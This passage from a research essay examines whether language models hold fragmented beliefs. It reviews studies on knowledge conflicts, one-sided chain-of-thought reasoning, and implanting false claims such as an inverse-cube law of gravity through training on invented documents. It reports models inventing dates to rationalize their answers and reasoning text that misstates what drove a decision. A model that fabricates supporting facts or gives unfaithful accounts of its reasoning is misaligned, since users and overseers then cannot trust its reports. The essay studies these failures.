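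The researchers then asked for the date of *Puratchikkaaran* directly. Without thinking, the model replied all five times that it had no specific information. With thinking, it gave dates ranging from 1987 to 2013. It seems to have had no stored date, so the question's wording can't have made it retrieve one fragment instead of another. The model invented a premise, as steered models did in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. It expressed doubt about the dates in 32% of its thinking texts but never in its final answers. Still, the case is weak evidence about conflicts between beliefs, because the text covered a gap in the model's knowledge and there was no second belief to reconcile.

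### What the model knows and what it uses

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, come closer to separating the two explanations because they tested each model's factual knowledge separately from its comparisons. They asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for numbers such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile. They also asked which river was longer, in both orders and several wordings. The models would have been right more often if they had followed their own numbers.

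In most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the names affected accuracy more than the model's own numbers did. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Fame had a smaller effect, and models tended to treat the better-known item as bigger. These questions asked for a name, so a bias toward "yes" or "no" can't be the only source of such contradictions.

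This is fragmentation, because the model can state the lengths when asked but doesn't reliably use them when it compares. In the largest models, the numbers had more influence, especially when they were far apart. When the numbers and the surface cues supported different answers, a 32-billion-parameter model tended to follow the numbers if the gap was large and the cues if it was small. This is roughly what we would expect if the model weighed the two against each other, because a cue that won a close case would have lost if the numbers had been further apart. But the pattern comes from comparing different questions, since Lehmann and colleagues didn't change any of the numbers a model had stored.

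They also let the Qwen3 models reason before answering. Agreement between the models' answers and their own numbers rose by only about 5 to 9 percentage points, as did accuracy, and a good deal of inconsistency remained. Writing down both numbers and comparing them would have made the agreement nearly complete.

Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found signs of both explanations. In many cases the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers that supported its choice, which looks like rationalization. In others, it wrote different numbers from the ones it had given when asked directly, and these were sometimes closer to the truth. This looks like recall that depends on the prompt. The researchers give no counts, and reading alone can't always distinguish the two, because a number looks the same whether it changed to suit an answer or changed with the wording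 of the prompt.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Both explanations predict contradictory answers with plausible reasons. They disagree about whether the answer leads to the facts or the facts lead to the answer, so the useful experiments change one and watch the other. For a pair of film questions, they might look like this:

| Change | If a lean fixes the answer | If the wording changes recall |
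|---|---|---|
| Show the comparison, but ask only for the two dates | Dates stay the same in both orders | Dates change with the order |
| State both dates in the prompt | Some contradictions remain, with switched arguments | Contradictions disappear |
| Replace a date in the reasoning and let the model continue | The answer tends to stay, and the model finds another reason for it | The answer follows the new date |
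| Steer against the lean before the reasoning starts | The answer changes, and the stated facts change to fit it | Dates, and so answers, mostly stay the same |

The first test seems the most informative. Suppose a model only has to supply dates, and it dates a film to 1990 in 95 of 100 attempts, regardless of the order in which the names appear. If it starts dating the film to 2008 once it also has to answer "yes" or "no", the need to give a verdict changed the date. If instead the date changes with the order of the names even when the model only supplies dates, the wording affects recall before any verdict is needed.

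The other tests are less decisive. A model with a strong lean might still answer correctly when both dates are in front of it, because they leave little room to rationalize, so the lean could remain even if the contradictions disappear. In the third test, a model may also follow a new date only because it treats any text it appears to have written as true. Implanting the facts in the model would help, because researchers would then know what it had learned about each film.

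### A premise that contradicts stored knowledge

In the experiments so far, both sides of the conflict come from what the model learned in training. Researchers have more control when one side is in the prompt, because they can change it. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) used questions that require both the prompt and what the model learned in training, such as "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model must set aside its belief that Paris is in France but keep its belief that the tower is in Paris.

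Even so, the answer "Italy" doesn't prove that the model combined anything, since it could have copied the word from the premise. A control question can test for this by asking in which country the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada. A model that copies will answer "Canada" instead of "France".

For large models, the researchers used yes/no questions about causes, on which guessing would score 50%. They tested GPT-4o with and without written reasoning, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Before any extra training, the results were roughly as follows:

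| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

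In the third row, the models mostly failed to combine the premise with the other information they needed, even though the premise was in the prompt and they could write out the rest in their reasoning. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as swinging between the stored fact and the premise. If so, each answer followed only one of the two beliefs, and which one varied from question to question.

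The score can't confirm this, because a model that guessed would also get about half right. The wording of the prompt may also have lowered the score. The question in the direct version was whether one event "logically" causes another, so a careful reader could accept the premise about deserts and still answer "no" about cacti. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so the result is better evidence that this type of failure can occur than that current models still show it.

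Yamin and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on linked, invented facts until it could chain two of them, then fine-tuned it on questions with a counterfactual premise. The network quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise named, so it did well when that was the answer. It never learned to ignore an irrelevant premise, although a third of its fine-tuning questions required that. When the researchers mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type. As in Karmim and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, networks seem to combine information more readily if they are trained to do so while learning it.

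### A document that contradicts the model

A prompt can also include a document that contains a false claim. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified what each model consistently believed, then gave it a passage that agreed with that belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

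When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage it was given agreed with that knowledge. Accuracy fell to 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly and to 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The model often followed the passage despite the instructions, but much less often when the passage clashed with common sense, so its stored knowledge affected its answers. That knowledge may have been its general knowledge of what moons and parties are like, rather than its particular belief about the grooves.

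Sun and colleagues also tested whether a passage became more persuasive when they added an explanation of why it disagreed with the model's belief. As a control, they repeated the original passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. When the task was to follow the passage, repetition helped about as much as the explanation, or more. If the model had weighed the evidence, the explanation should have helped more than repetition.

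One of their tasks asked models to present both the passage's answer and their own. A model that does this has made both beliefs available at once, which is some evidence of integration on the dispositional view. But presenting both answers doesn't resolve the conflict between them, so success on this task isn't evidence that the model weighed one against the other.

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier studies disagreed about whether models rely on documents because they tested three different situations: the model only sees a document, the model has already committed to an answer, or the prompt specifies which source to use. He tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and paired each question with a sentence that gave a false answer.

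When the sentence came with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted its answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. The models resisted more if they had first answered the question themselves, especially when the subject was well known:

| Model | Adopts the sentence's answer, obscure subjects | Adopts the sentence's answer, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
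| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |

A question about who directed a film has one answer, so a model's answer can follow only one source. But the table suggests that the other belief still had an effect in most of these models, since their answers contradicted the sentence more often when the model had presumably seen the true answer many times in training.

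Guessing may explain part of this. Without the sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they had probably guessed at many of the obscure ones. A model that guessed has little or no belief for the sentence to contradict. When the prompt merely reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama adopted the sentence's answer on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on only 57% of those it had got right. Separating a weak belief from no belief would require using only questions that a model answers the same way every time.

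Instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, they adopted its answer essentially every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Claude, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. In each case the model could have given either answer, and the instruction mostly determined which one it gave.

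GPT-5.5 resisted the document far better here than GPT-5.2 did in the experiments on plausible passages. This is likely because GPT-5.5 is newer, it received an explicit warning, and the contradiction was one bare sentence instead of a whole passage.

Neither study examined what the models wrote before giving their answers. Jeripity Venkata recorded only which source each answer followed, and put hedged replies and refusals into a third group that he left out of the main analysis. This group made up about a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in the conversations where it had already answered. These replies would be a good place to look for real attempts to reconcile the two sources.

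### Strong first beliefs and one-sided reasoning

If one belief wins before the reasoning starts, its strength should show in the text. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured a model's belief by the probabilities P₁, ..., Pₙ that it gave to the *n* options before any reasoning. For the strength of the belief they used the entropy

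H = −(1 / log n) Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ,

which is 0 when the model is certain of one option and 1 when it finds all of them equally likely.

On commonsense questions, Mistral 7B produced shorter reasoning when its initial belief was strong. The text included fewer arguments against the other options and more often supported the answer the model already favored. This pattern would appear if the text only justified an answer already chosen, but also if the question was easy and the model could already answer it correctly, so the correlation does little to distinguish the two explanations.

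A second experiment is more useful because it put belief and text in conflict. The researchers gave one model reasoning that another model had written in favor of a different answer. They used only reasoning that seemed sufficient to support its conclusion, then recorded how often the reader adopted that conclusion:

| Reader and questions | Strong first belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
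| OLMo2 7B, commonsense | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo2 7B, social situations | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B, social situations | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Both the text and the earlier belief seem to have affected the answers here, since the text changed many of them but fewer when the belief against it was strong. That is closer to weighing the two than anything in the reversed questions, though each answer still followed either the text or the belief. The models may also have resisted for a good reason, since strong beliefs are probably right more often, which would make the text opposing them wrong more often. A model's own text can also fail to change its answer. Barez and colleagues mention mathematics problems in which a model writes a mistaken step and still gives the right answer, apparently from memory.

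He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A person who weighs evidence fairly shouldn't be able to predict which way their own belief will move. If they expected to become more confident, they should be more confident already. So if *b* is the probability they give a claim now and Δb is the later change, then for every starting value p,

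E[Δb | b = p] = 0.

To test whether models meet this standard, the researchers fitted the line Δb = M·b + c to many pieces of reasoning, where b is the model's belief in a claim before reasoning and Δb is the change in that belief afterward. The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero for a fair reasoner. A positive score means that claims the model initially rates as likely tend to gain more support, or lose less, than claims it rates as unlikely.

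The experiments tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from an online debate forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. For GPT-4o on the debate forum, it was 0.067. At that score, a belief that started at 80% would change by about 3 percentage points more in the upward direction at each step than one that started at 30%. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

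He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, and it suggests that the reasoning often strengthens the view the model already favored. But they measured belief by having another language model read the text and estimate how confident it sounded. People often write tentatively at first and firmly at the end, and models learned from their writing. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one claim and 10% sure of another throughout its reasoning. If its text suggests 70% and 30% at the start but 90% and 10% at the end, the changes are +20 and −20 points, and the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. That would seem to show strong entrenchment, even though the model's beliefs stayed the same.

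On recall questions, Boppana and colleagues found that a probe could read the model's answer before the text revealed it. One could recalculate the Martingale Score from a probe's readings over the same reasoning. If the score stayed positive, the reasoning would be strengthening the favored belief, but if it fell to zero, the text would only be stating a conclusion the model had already reached.

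## Whether integration outlasts the text, and what that means for attributed beliefs and desires

When Lewis came to think that the street and the railroad both run diagonally, he presumably kept that belief and didn't go back to his old ones. A language model can reach the same conclusion and lose it when the conversation ends, because writing it down doesn't change the weights. In the next conversation, a question about Nassau Street may bring up the east-west belief again.

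Integration can be episodic or lasting. It is episodic if two fragments together determine a conclusion within one conversation, and lasting if the model can also use that conclusion in later conversations. Cutting a reasoning trace short or probing it can reveal only episodic integration.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) don't think this loss shows that models can't change their minds. Their reasons are that models update on what they read within a conversation and that people forget things too. That seems right about a single conversation, but human forgetting is less complete. Someone who forgets an argument often remembers its conclusion, while a model with no saved notes returns to exactly the state it was in before the conversation. An agent that saves notes to a file can carry a conclusion forward, but only into sessions where it reads the file.

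### How far a new conclusion has to spread

Elga and Rayo's model of logical thought sets a much higher standard for integration than reconciling beliefs in one conversation. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, divides this standard into two requirements. When a thinker works out that one thing follows from another, the fragment guiding them at that moment has to incorporate the inference. Every other fragment then has to incorporate it too, so that the new information is available under all conditions.

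Egan objects that the second requirement is far too demanding, since even very logical people would fail it. He suggests treating how widely a conclusion spreads as a separate achievement, perhaps one that comes in degrees. On this view, someone reasons well if the active fragment improves, and does better the more widely the improvement spreads.

Grading the spread also makes sense for language models. Suppose an experimenter opens 20 new conversations that bring up Nassau Street in different ways, such as by asking for directions, a map or the position of the evening sun. If the model's answers fit the diagonal in 3 of the 20, the joint conclusion has spread to 15% of the tested conditions. Writing out a perfect reconciliation in a 21st conversation won't change that figure, because it doesn't change the weights. The written reasoning therefore meets Egan's first requirement but doesn't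 help meet the second.

A model might still reach the diagonal in all 20 conversations by reasoning it out from scratch each time. It would then have a lasting ability to integrate the two beliefs, even though it never stored the result. But it would integrate them only when it had room to reason and both beliefs came up.

### Implanting a belief and testing its depth

Training can change what a model believes across conversations. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims in models and measured how far each claim behaved like ordinary knowledge. They call this belief depth, and it has three parts:

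- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks that are only indirectly related to it.
- Robustness: the model holds to the claim when it examines its own beliefs or someone argues against it.
- Internal representation: the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

They chose 24 false claims of four kinds, which differ in how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows:

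| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports the model has read |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts general knowledge on inspection |
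| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

In the main experiments, the researchers implanted claims in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. In the first, they put arguments for the claim in a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. Another model wrote 20 such prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one. In the second, they used an editing method to change the weights that link a subject to a fact. In the third, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

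For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they tested generality by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

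| Method | Uses the claim in related tasks | Holds to the claim under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly, except for egregious claims | Often gives it up |
| Direct editing | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on documents | Mostly, except for egregious claims in practical tasks | Mostly, except for some egregious claims |

A written reconciliation is more like a system prompt than like document training, because it adds information to the context without changing the weights. The prompting results therefore suggest that the model might use a conclusion reached in the text for several related tasks while the text is there, but still drop it when challenged. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts contradicted what the model knew, whereas a good reconciliation would agree with much of it.

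Beliefs learned from the training documents carried over to other languages. The documents were all in English, but the model gave answers based on the false claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. When Slocum and colleagues instead used 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well as it did after training on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in related tasks. Similarly, networks in the multi-hop experiments had to be trained on facts in combination before they could combine them without writing out the steps. A model that learns a belief in only one kind of setting may use it mainly in that setting.

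Training can also lead a model to believe claims from documents it can recognize as untrustworthy. The researchers began every document with a warning that its contents were false. When asked, the model could easily tell from the warning that a document was untrustworthy. Yet the warnings reduced belief only in egregious claims, and the model still came to treat the others as true.

### The false law of gravity

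Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter. Under an inverse cube law, it would fall to an eighth. After document training, a model used the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems. But when it was shown a passage stating that law and asked what was wrong with the passage, it correctly identified the law as false.

An access table would list these as two rows with opposite entries. The request to find an error may have helped, since it implies that there is one, and the cube law is the obvious candidate. But that can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on more plausible falsehoods usually failed to find them when given the same request. The gravity model must have kept enough knowledge of real physics to reject the law, but it didn't use that knowledge on ordinary physics problems.

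If the conversation containing the critique went on to a physics problem, the model might use the correct law because its rejection of the cube law would still be in the context. Once the rejection was no longer in the context, as in a new conversation, the old split would return.

The strength of the model's original knowledge also affected how well the implanting worked. In most tests, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how often the trained model favored the false claim. Old knowledge and new documents both influenced the outcome, which looks like weighing, though it happened during training and involved no reasoning text. But an average across questions can't distinguish a moderately strong belief from a fragmented one, which the model accepts in some settings and rejects in others.

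### Whether longer reasoning dislodges an implanted belief

If a model brought its beliefs together and weighed them in its reasoning text, longer reasoning should help it notice that an implanted claim conflicts with everything else it knows. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and six claims, two of them egregious. They lengthened the reasoning by asking for up to 30 steps, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, or forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case, the instructions told the model to question how reliable its knowledge was and to look for contradictions.

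None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the false claims. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that. The model started on one side and finished on the other in 10% of traces or fewer. When it switched, it usually moved toward the truth on egregious claims and away from it on plausible ones.

In one trace about baking, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but decided on 450°F. It may have weighed the two temperatures, or the implanted belief may have already determined the answer, with 350°F mentioned but having no effect on it. To tell which, an experimenter would have to weaken the implanted belief, perhaps by training on fewer documents, and see whether the model then started choosing 350°F after the same mention of it.

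The result is evidence against the idea that writing at length naturally exposes conflicts between beliefs, but it leaves open whether reasoning can expose them. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question firmly held beliefs, and current models may behave differently from Qwen3-32B. A partial reconciliation, such as a reply that bakers use different temperatures for different cakes, would also most likely appear in ambiguous answers, which their scoring left out.

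### Desires depend on beliefs

If a model holds a belief only in some contexts, it is also harder to say what the model wants. Belief and desire can only be defined together on Stalnaker's account in *Inquiry*, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote. An agent desires P if it tends to do things that would make P true in a world where its beliefs hold. It believes P if it tends to do things that would satisfy its desires in a world where P and its other beliefs hold.

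In the notation of belief states, let B be the set of worlds the agent hasn't excluded and let A be the set of worlds where it performs a certain action. In the simplest case, the action counts as a way of bringing about P when

B ∩ A ⊆ P.

In words, P is true in every world where the agent's beliefs are true and it performs the action. The actual world needn't be one of them, so someone who puts salt in her coffee, believing it's sugar, still wants sweet coffee.

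One action isn't enough to establish a desire, since it may bring about many things. The definition concerns dispositions, so it matters what the agent would do if its options or beliefs were different. Fragmented beliefs complicate this further, because B differs from one condition to another.

### A purchasing agent with two prices

Suppose a company trains a language model on its records and lets it order office supplies. The model has learned from old contracts that a supplier called Ashby charges $40 for a box of paper, and from recent invoices that Ashby charges $60. A rival supplier, Birch, charges $50. The model retrieves only the contract price when it places an order, and only the invoice price when someone asks it for a price report.

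The agent orders 20 boxes from Ashby. If we count the belief that a box costs $40, the agent expected to pay $800 instead of $1,000, and a desire to spend as little as possible explains the order. If we count the belief that a box costs $60, the agent expected to pay $1,200 when it could have paid $1,000, so it seems to want something else, such as to give Ashby the business. A manager who has just read the agent's price report could reasonably suspect a hidden preference for Ashby.

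The manager has taken the belief from one condition and the action from another. The order should be paired with the $40 belief, which was the one available when the agent ordered. The agent may still deserve criticism. Egan points out that people can act sensibly on what they bring to mind and still go wrong by failing to recall something they should have, such as a promise to pick up the children from school. The purchasing agent chose sensibly given the $40 belief, but it should also have used the invoices.

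This answer can't rest on choosing whichever pairing makes the agent look reasonable. As Egan warns, some pairing of beliefs with situations will always fit what an agent does, and there are even more if its values vary too. A person might decide about cake by its taste at one moment and by its effect on their health at another. Similarly, the agent might want to save money on some orders and favor Ashby on others. To choose between the explanations, we need cases where they predict different orders:

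| Belief guiding the order | Desire | 20 boxes | 200 boxes | 20 boxes after Birch cuts its price to $35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby charges $40 | Spend as little as possible | Ashby | Ashby | Birch |
| Ashby charges $60 | Spend as little as possible | Birch | Birch | Birch |
| Either price | Buy from Ashby | Ashby | Ashby | Ashby |
| Ashby charges $40 for 100 boxes or more, otherwise $60 | Spend as little as possible | Birch | Ashby | Birch |

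At the original prices, an agent that believes the old contracts and wants to save money behaves just like one that favors Ashby. After the price cut, the two behave differently, provided they know about it.

The last row shows what reasoning could contribute. Suppose that before ordering 20 boxes, the agent writes that the contracts covered bulk orders and the invoices covered small ones, so Ashby must charge $40 a box only for large quantities. As with Lewis's diagonal, neither fragment contained this price rule. If the agent then buys 20 boxes from Birch and, later in the conversation, 200 from Ashby, its belief in the rule is guiding its actions. We no longer have to choose between the two prices, and a desire to spend as little as possible explains both orders.

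But suppose the agent writes the same paragraph and still orders the 20 boxes from Ashby. The contract price may still have guided the order, or the agent may want to buy from Ashby whatever it costs. The paragraph makes an observer who takes it at face value more likely to mistake a failure to use a belief for a preference for Ashby, because the agent now appears to know that it is paying $200 too much. Reasoning text gives better grounds for attributing a desire only if the belief it states also guides what the agent does.

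Suppose instead that the joined belief did guide the orders, but only within that conversation. The next day the agent starts a new session and orders 20 boxes from Ashby again. It may have had the same desire to save money on both days but acted on different beliefs about the price.

Goldstein and Levinstein think this sort of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They offer two possible answers. One is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that the model pursues a single goal in every session, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. Fragmentation suggests a third possibility, in which the goal is stable and the model sincerely reports whichever belief is available at the time.

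### What behavior and internal states can each establish

Philosophers who define beliefs and desires by behavior would attribute a belief and a desire to the purchasing agent only if the two explained a pattern in its choices better than anything else. A few orders aren't enough, and the agent's internal workings matter only indirectly. If the company told the agent to minimize costs, Goldstein and Levinstein would say that the desire we attribute depends on that instruction. They see this dependence as one reason for doubt about current agents, though they also think an agent's success at long tasks is hard to dismiss.

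Representational accounts require something inside the agent that represents the price and plays the right part in causing its behavior. For example, a pattern of activations might represent "Ashby charges $40", appear when the agent orders, and change the order when an experimenter alters the pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein think this standard will be easier to apply to language models, because researchers can inspect everything inside them. But they note that instability is a problem here too, since a state that guides behavior under one prompt and not under another may not function as a belief.

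The agent's fault also differs between the two approaches. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a thin sense of rationality from a richer one that concerns internal states, and places the rule against contradictory beliefs in the richer sense. On that reading, an agent that stores both prices breaks the rule even while it writes a consistent paragraph. On a behavioral reading, the fault would be ordering by one price and reporting another.

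Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a system can settle such questions. They discuss four conditions for internal states to count as beliefs: the states should generally be true, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide what the system does. Even if a probe finds a state that seems to meet all four, the agent might only accept the claim without believing it. The purchasing agent, for example, could treat $40 as the price because company policy says to budget with contract prices. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the evidence and the practical stakes, because acceptance depends on the stakes and belief should follow the evidence. Friedman and Duede add that if beliefs are fragmented, finding them at all requires watching behavior in many contexts.

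The results on implanted beliefs support doubts about simple probes. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to false claims they had implanted in models through system prompts or training on documents. With both methods, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. But under pressure, the prompted models stopped asserting the false claims. A model can therefore lack a deep belief in a claim even when this probe classifies the claim as true.

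In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a new probe to tell the false ones from true statements in general. The probe picked out most of the false ones, but it failed on every claim about events after the end of the training data and on three of the five about earlier events. Some of the features it relied on responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent less plausible implanted claims a little like suppositions. That would fit acceptance better than belief, though the probe may also have picked up on odd wording in the invented documents.

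Friedman and Duede seem right that a probe reading needs support from behavior. But behavior alone leaves Egan's problem that too many pairings of beliefs and desires fit the same behavior. If researchers could find the price the agent used when it ordered, and show that changing it changed the order, they could rule out many of those pairings without running hundreds of purchasing tests.

Chalmers imagines a tool that would do this continuously. A thought log would list a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they arise. For the purchasing agent, part of it might read:

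> Judge: Ashby charges $40 a box.
> Goal: Spend as little as possible.
> Action: Order 20 boxes from Ashby.

A complete log would be endless, because anyone who believes one thing also believes countless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to active attitudes or to the most important ones. But a log of active attitudes would leave out the $60 price, which is stored in the weights and does not affect the order. The log could be used to explain this order, but it would not show that the next price report will contradict it. To detect fragmentation, the tool would also have to search for relevant beliefs that are inactive.

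Chalmers also proposes recording which attitudes support which others. When both prices appear in a trace, this record would show whether the order depended on one of them or on the rule that joined them. Chalmers warns that reasoning text, which looks like such a record, is often unfaithful and leaves out important attitudes. For the agent that wrote out the correct rule and ordered from Ashby anyway, a record copied from the text would include a belief that did not affect the order.

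### Whether a rationalization can become true

Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people's rationalization can be useful. A person acts, invents beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then adopts them. The invented reasons are false as an account of why the person acted, but they can guide later behavior.

There is good evidence that people do adopt them. In a classic experiment, people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, and are more likely to make the same choice again. This happens even when they can't remember what they chose.

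Cushman's explanation is that much behavior comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which can contain information that a person has never put into words. In Fiji, a norm forbids pregnant women to eat certain seafood. Most of it is toxic and especially risky for a fetus, but many women follow the norm without knowing that. A woman who explains her behavior by supposing that the seafood is dangerous forms a true belief, which she can then use where the norm doesn't apply, for example to keep the seafood away from a sick relative.

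For this to work, the behavior must carry some information. Imagine another purchasing agent, with no stored prices but a habit of buying from Ashby. Before considering its habit, it gives a probability of 30% to Ashby being the cheaper supplier. Suppose that such a habit would develop 90% of the time if Ashby were cheaper and 20% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the habit should raise the probability to

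(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 66%.

If the habit were equally likely either way, the probability would stay at 30%. Treating "Ashby is cheaper" as settled would be a mistake in both cases, but a much worse one in the second.

Several replies to Cushman question how often rationalization improves people's beliefs. Altay and Mercier (2020) argue that it mainly protects people's reputations, and that it affects behavior because others hold them to the reasons they give. Sarnecka and co-authors argue that rationalization sometimes works by making beliefs less accurate, and that its main benefit is making people more predictable to potential partners. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) calls Cushman's idea intriguing but denies that rationalization is mostly right on average, because its benefits depend on the subject matter.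 In his reply, *Rationalization as representational exchange* (2020), Cushman distinguishes motivated reasoning from the information transfer he is describing, and accepts that they have different functions and consequences.

Part of the argument applies to language models. Training shapes a model's habits much as reward shapes a person's, so an answer the model can't properly explain may still contain information. If a model favors Ashby because Ashby was cheaper in thousands of past orders, then once it writes "Ashby is probably cheaper", it can use that information to answer a question about next year's budget. But a general tendency to answer "yes" contains no information about which of two films came out later. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented release dates to support its answers, adopting those dates would only have spread the error to other answers.

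Rationalization can also make an agent's attitudes fit together without integrating the conflicting fragments. The first purchasing agent, having ordered from Ashby, could write that Ashby's prices are low, or that reliable delivery matters more than price. Either claim would make the order look sensible, and the agent could write it without weighing the contracts against the invoices. If the agent then kept choosing reliable suppliers over cheap ones, we would attribute a new desire for reliability to it on Stalnaker's account, even though that desire had nothing to do with the first order.

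The adoption mostly doesn't carry over to models. The people who chose the toaster still preferred it later. A model reads its own reasons and may follow them for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't keep them afterward. Altay and Mercier's explanation also has a counterpart in models. When a user quotes the model's stated reasons back to it, those reasons enter the context again, and the model may then give answers consistent with them.

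Reasons can last if they get into training data. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that a good justification invented after the fact can become a real cause of similar behavior later, if other people repeat it widely enough. Something like this could happen when developers train new models on text that older models wrote. In Slocum's experiments, it usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents for a model to adopt a false claim, so a single paragraph about Ashby's prices would probably have little effect. But if models produced the same rationalization thousands of times in many settings, a later model might believe it before starting to write.
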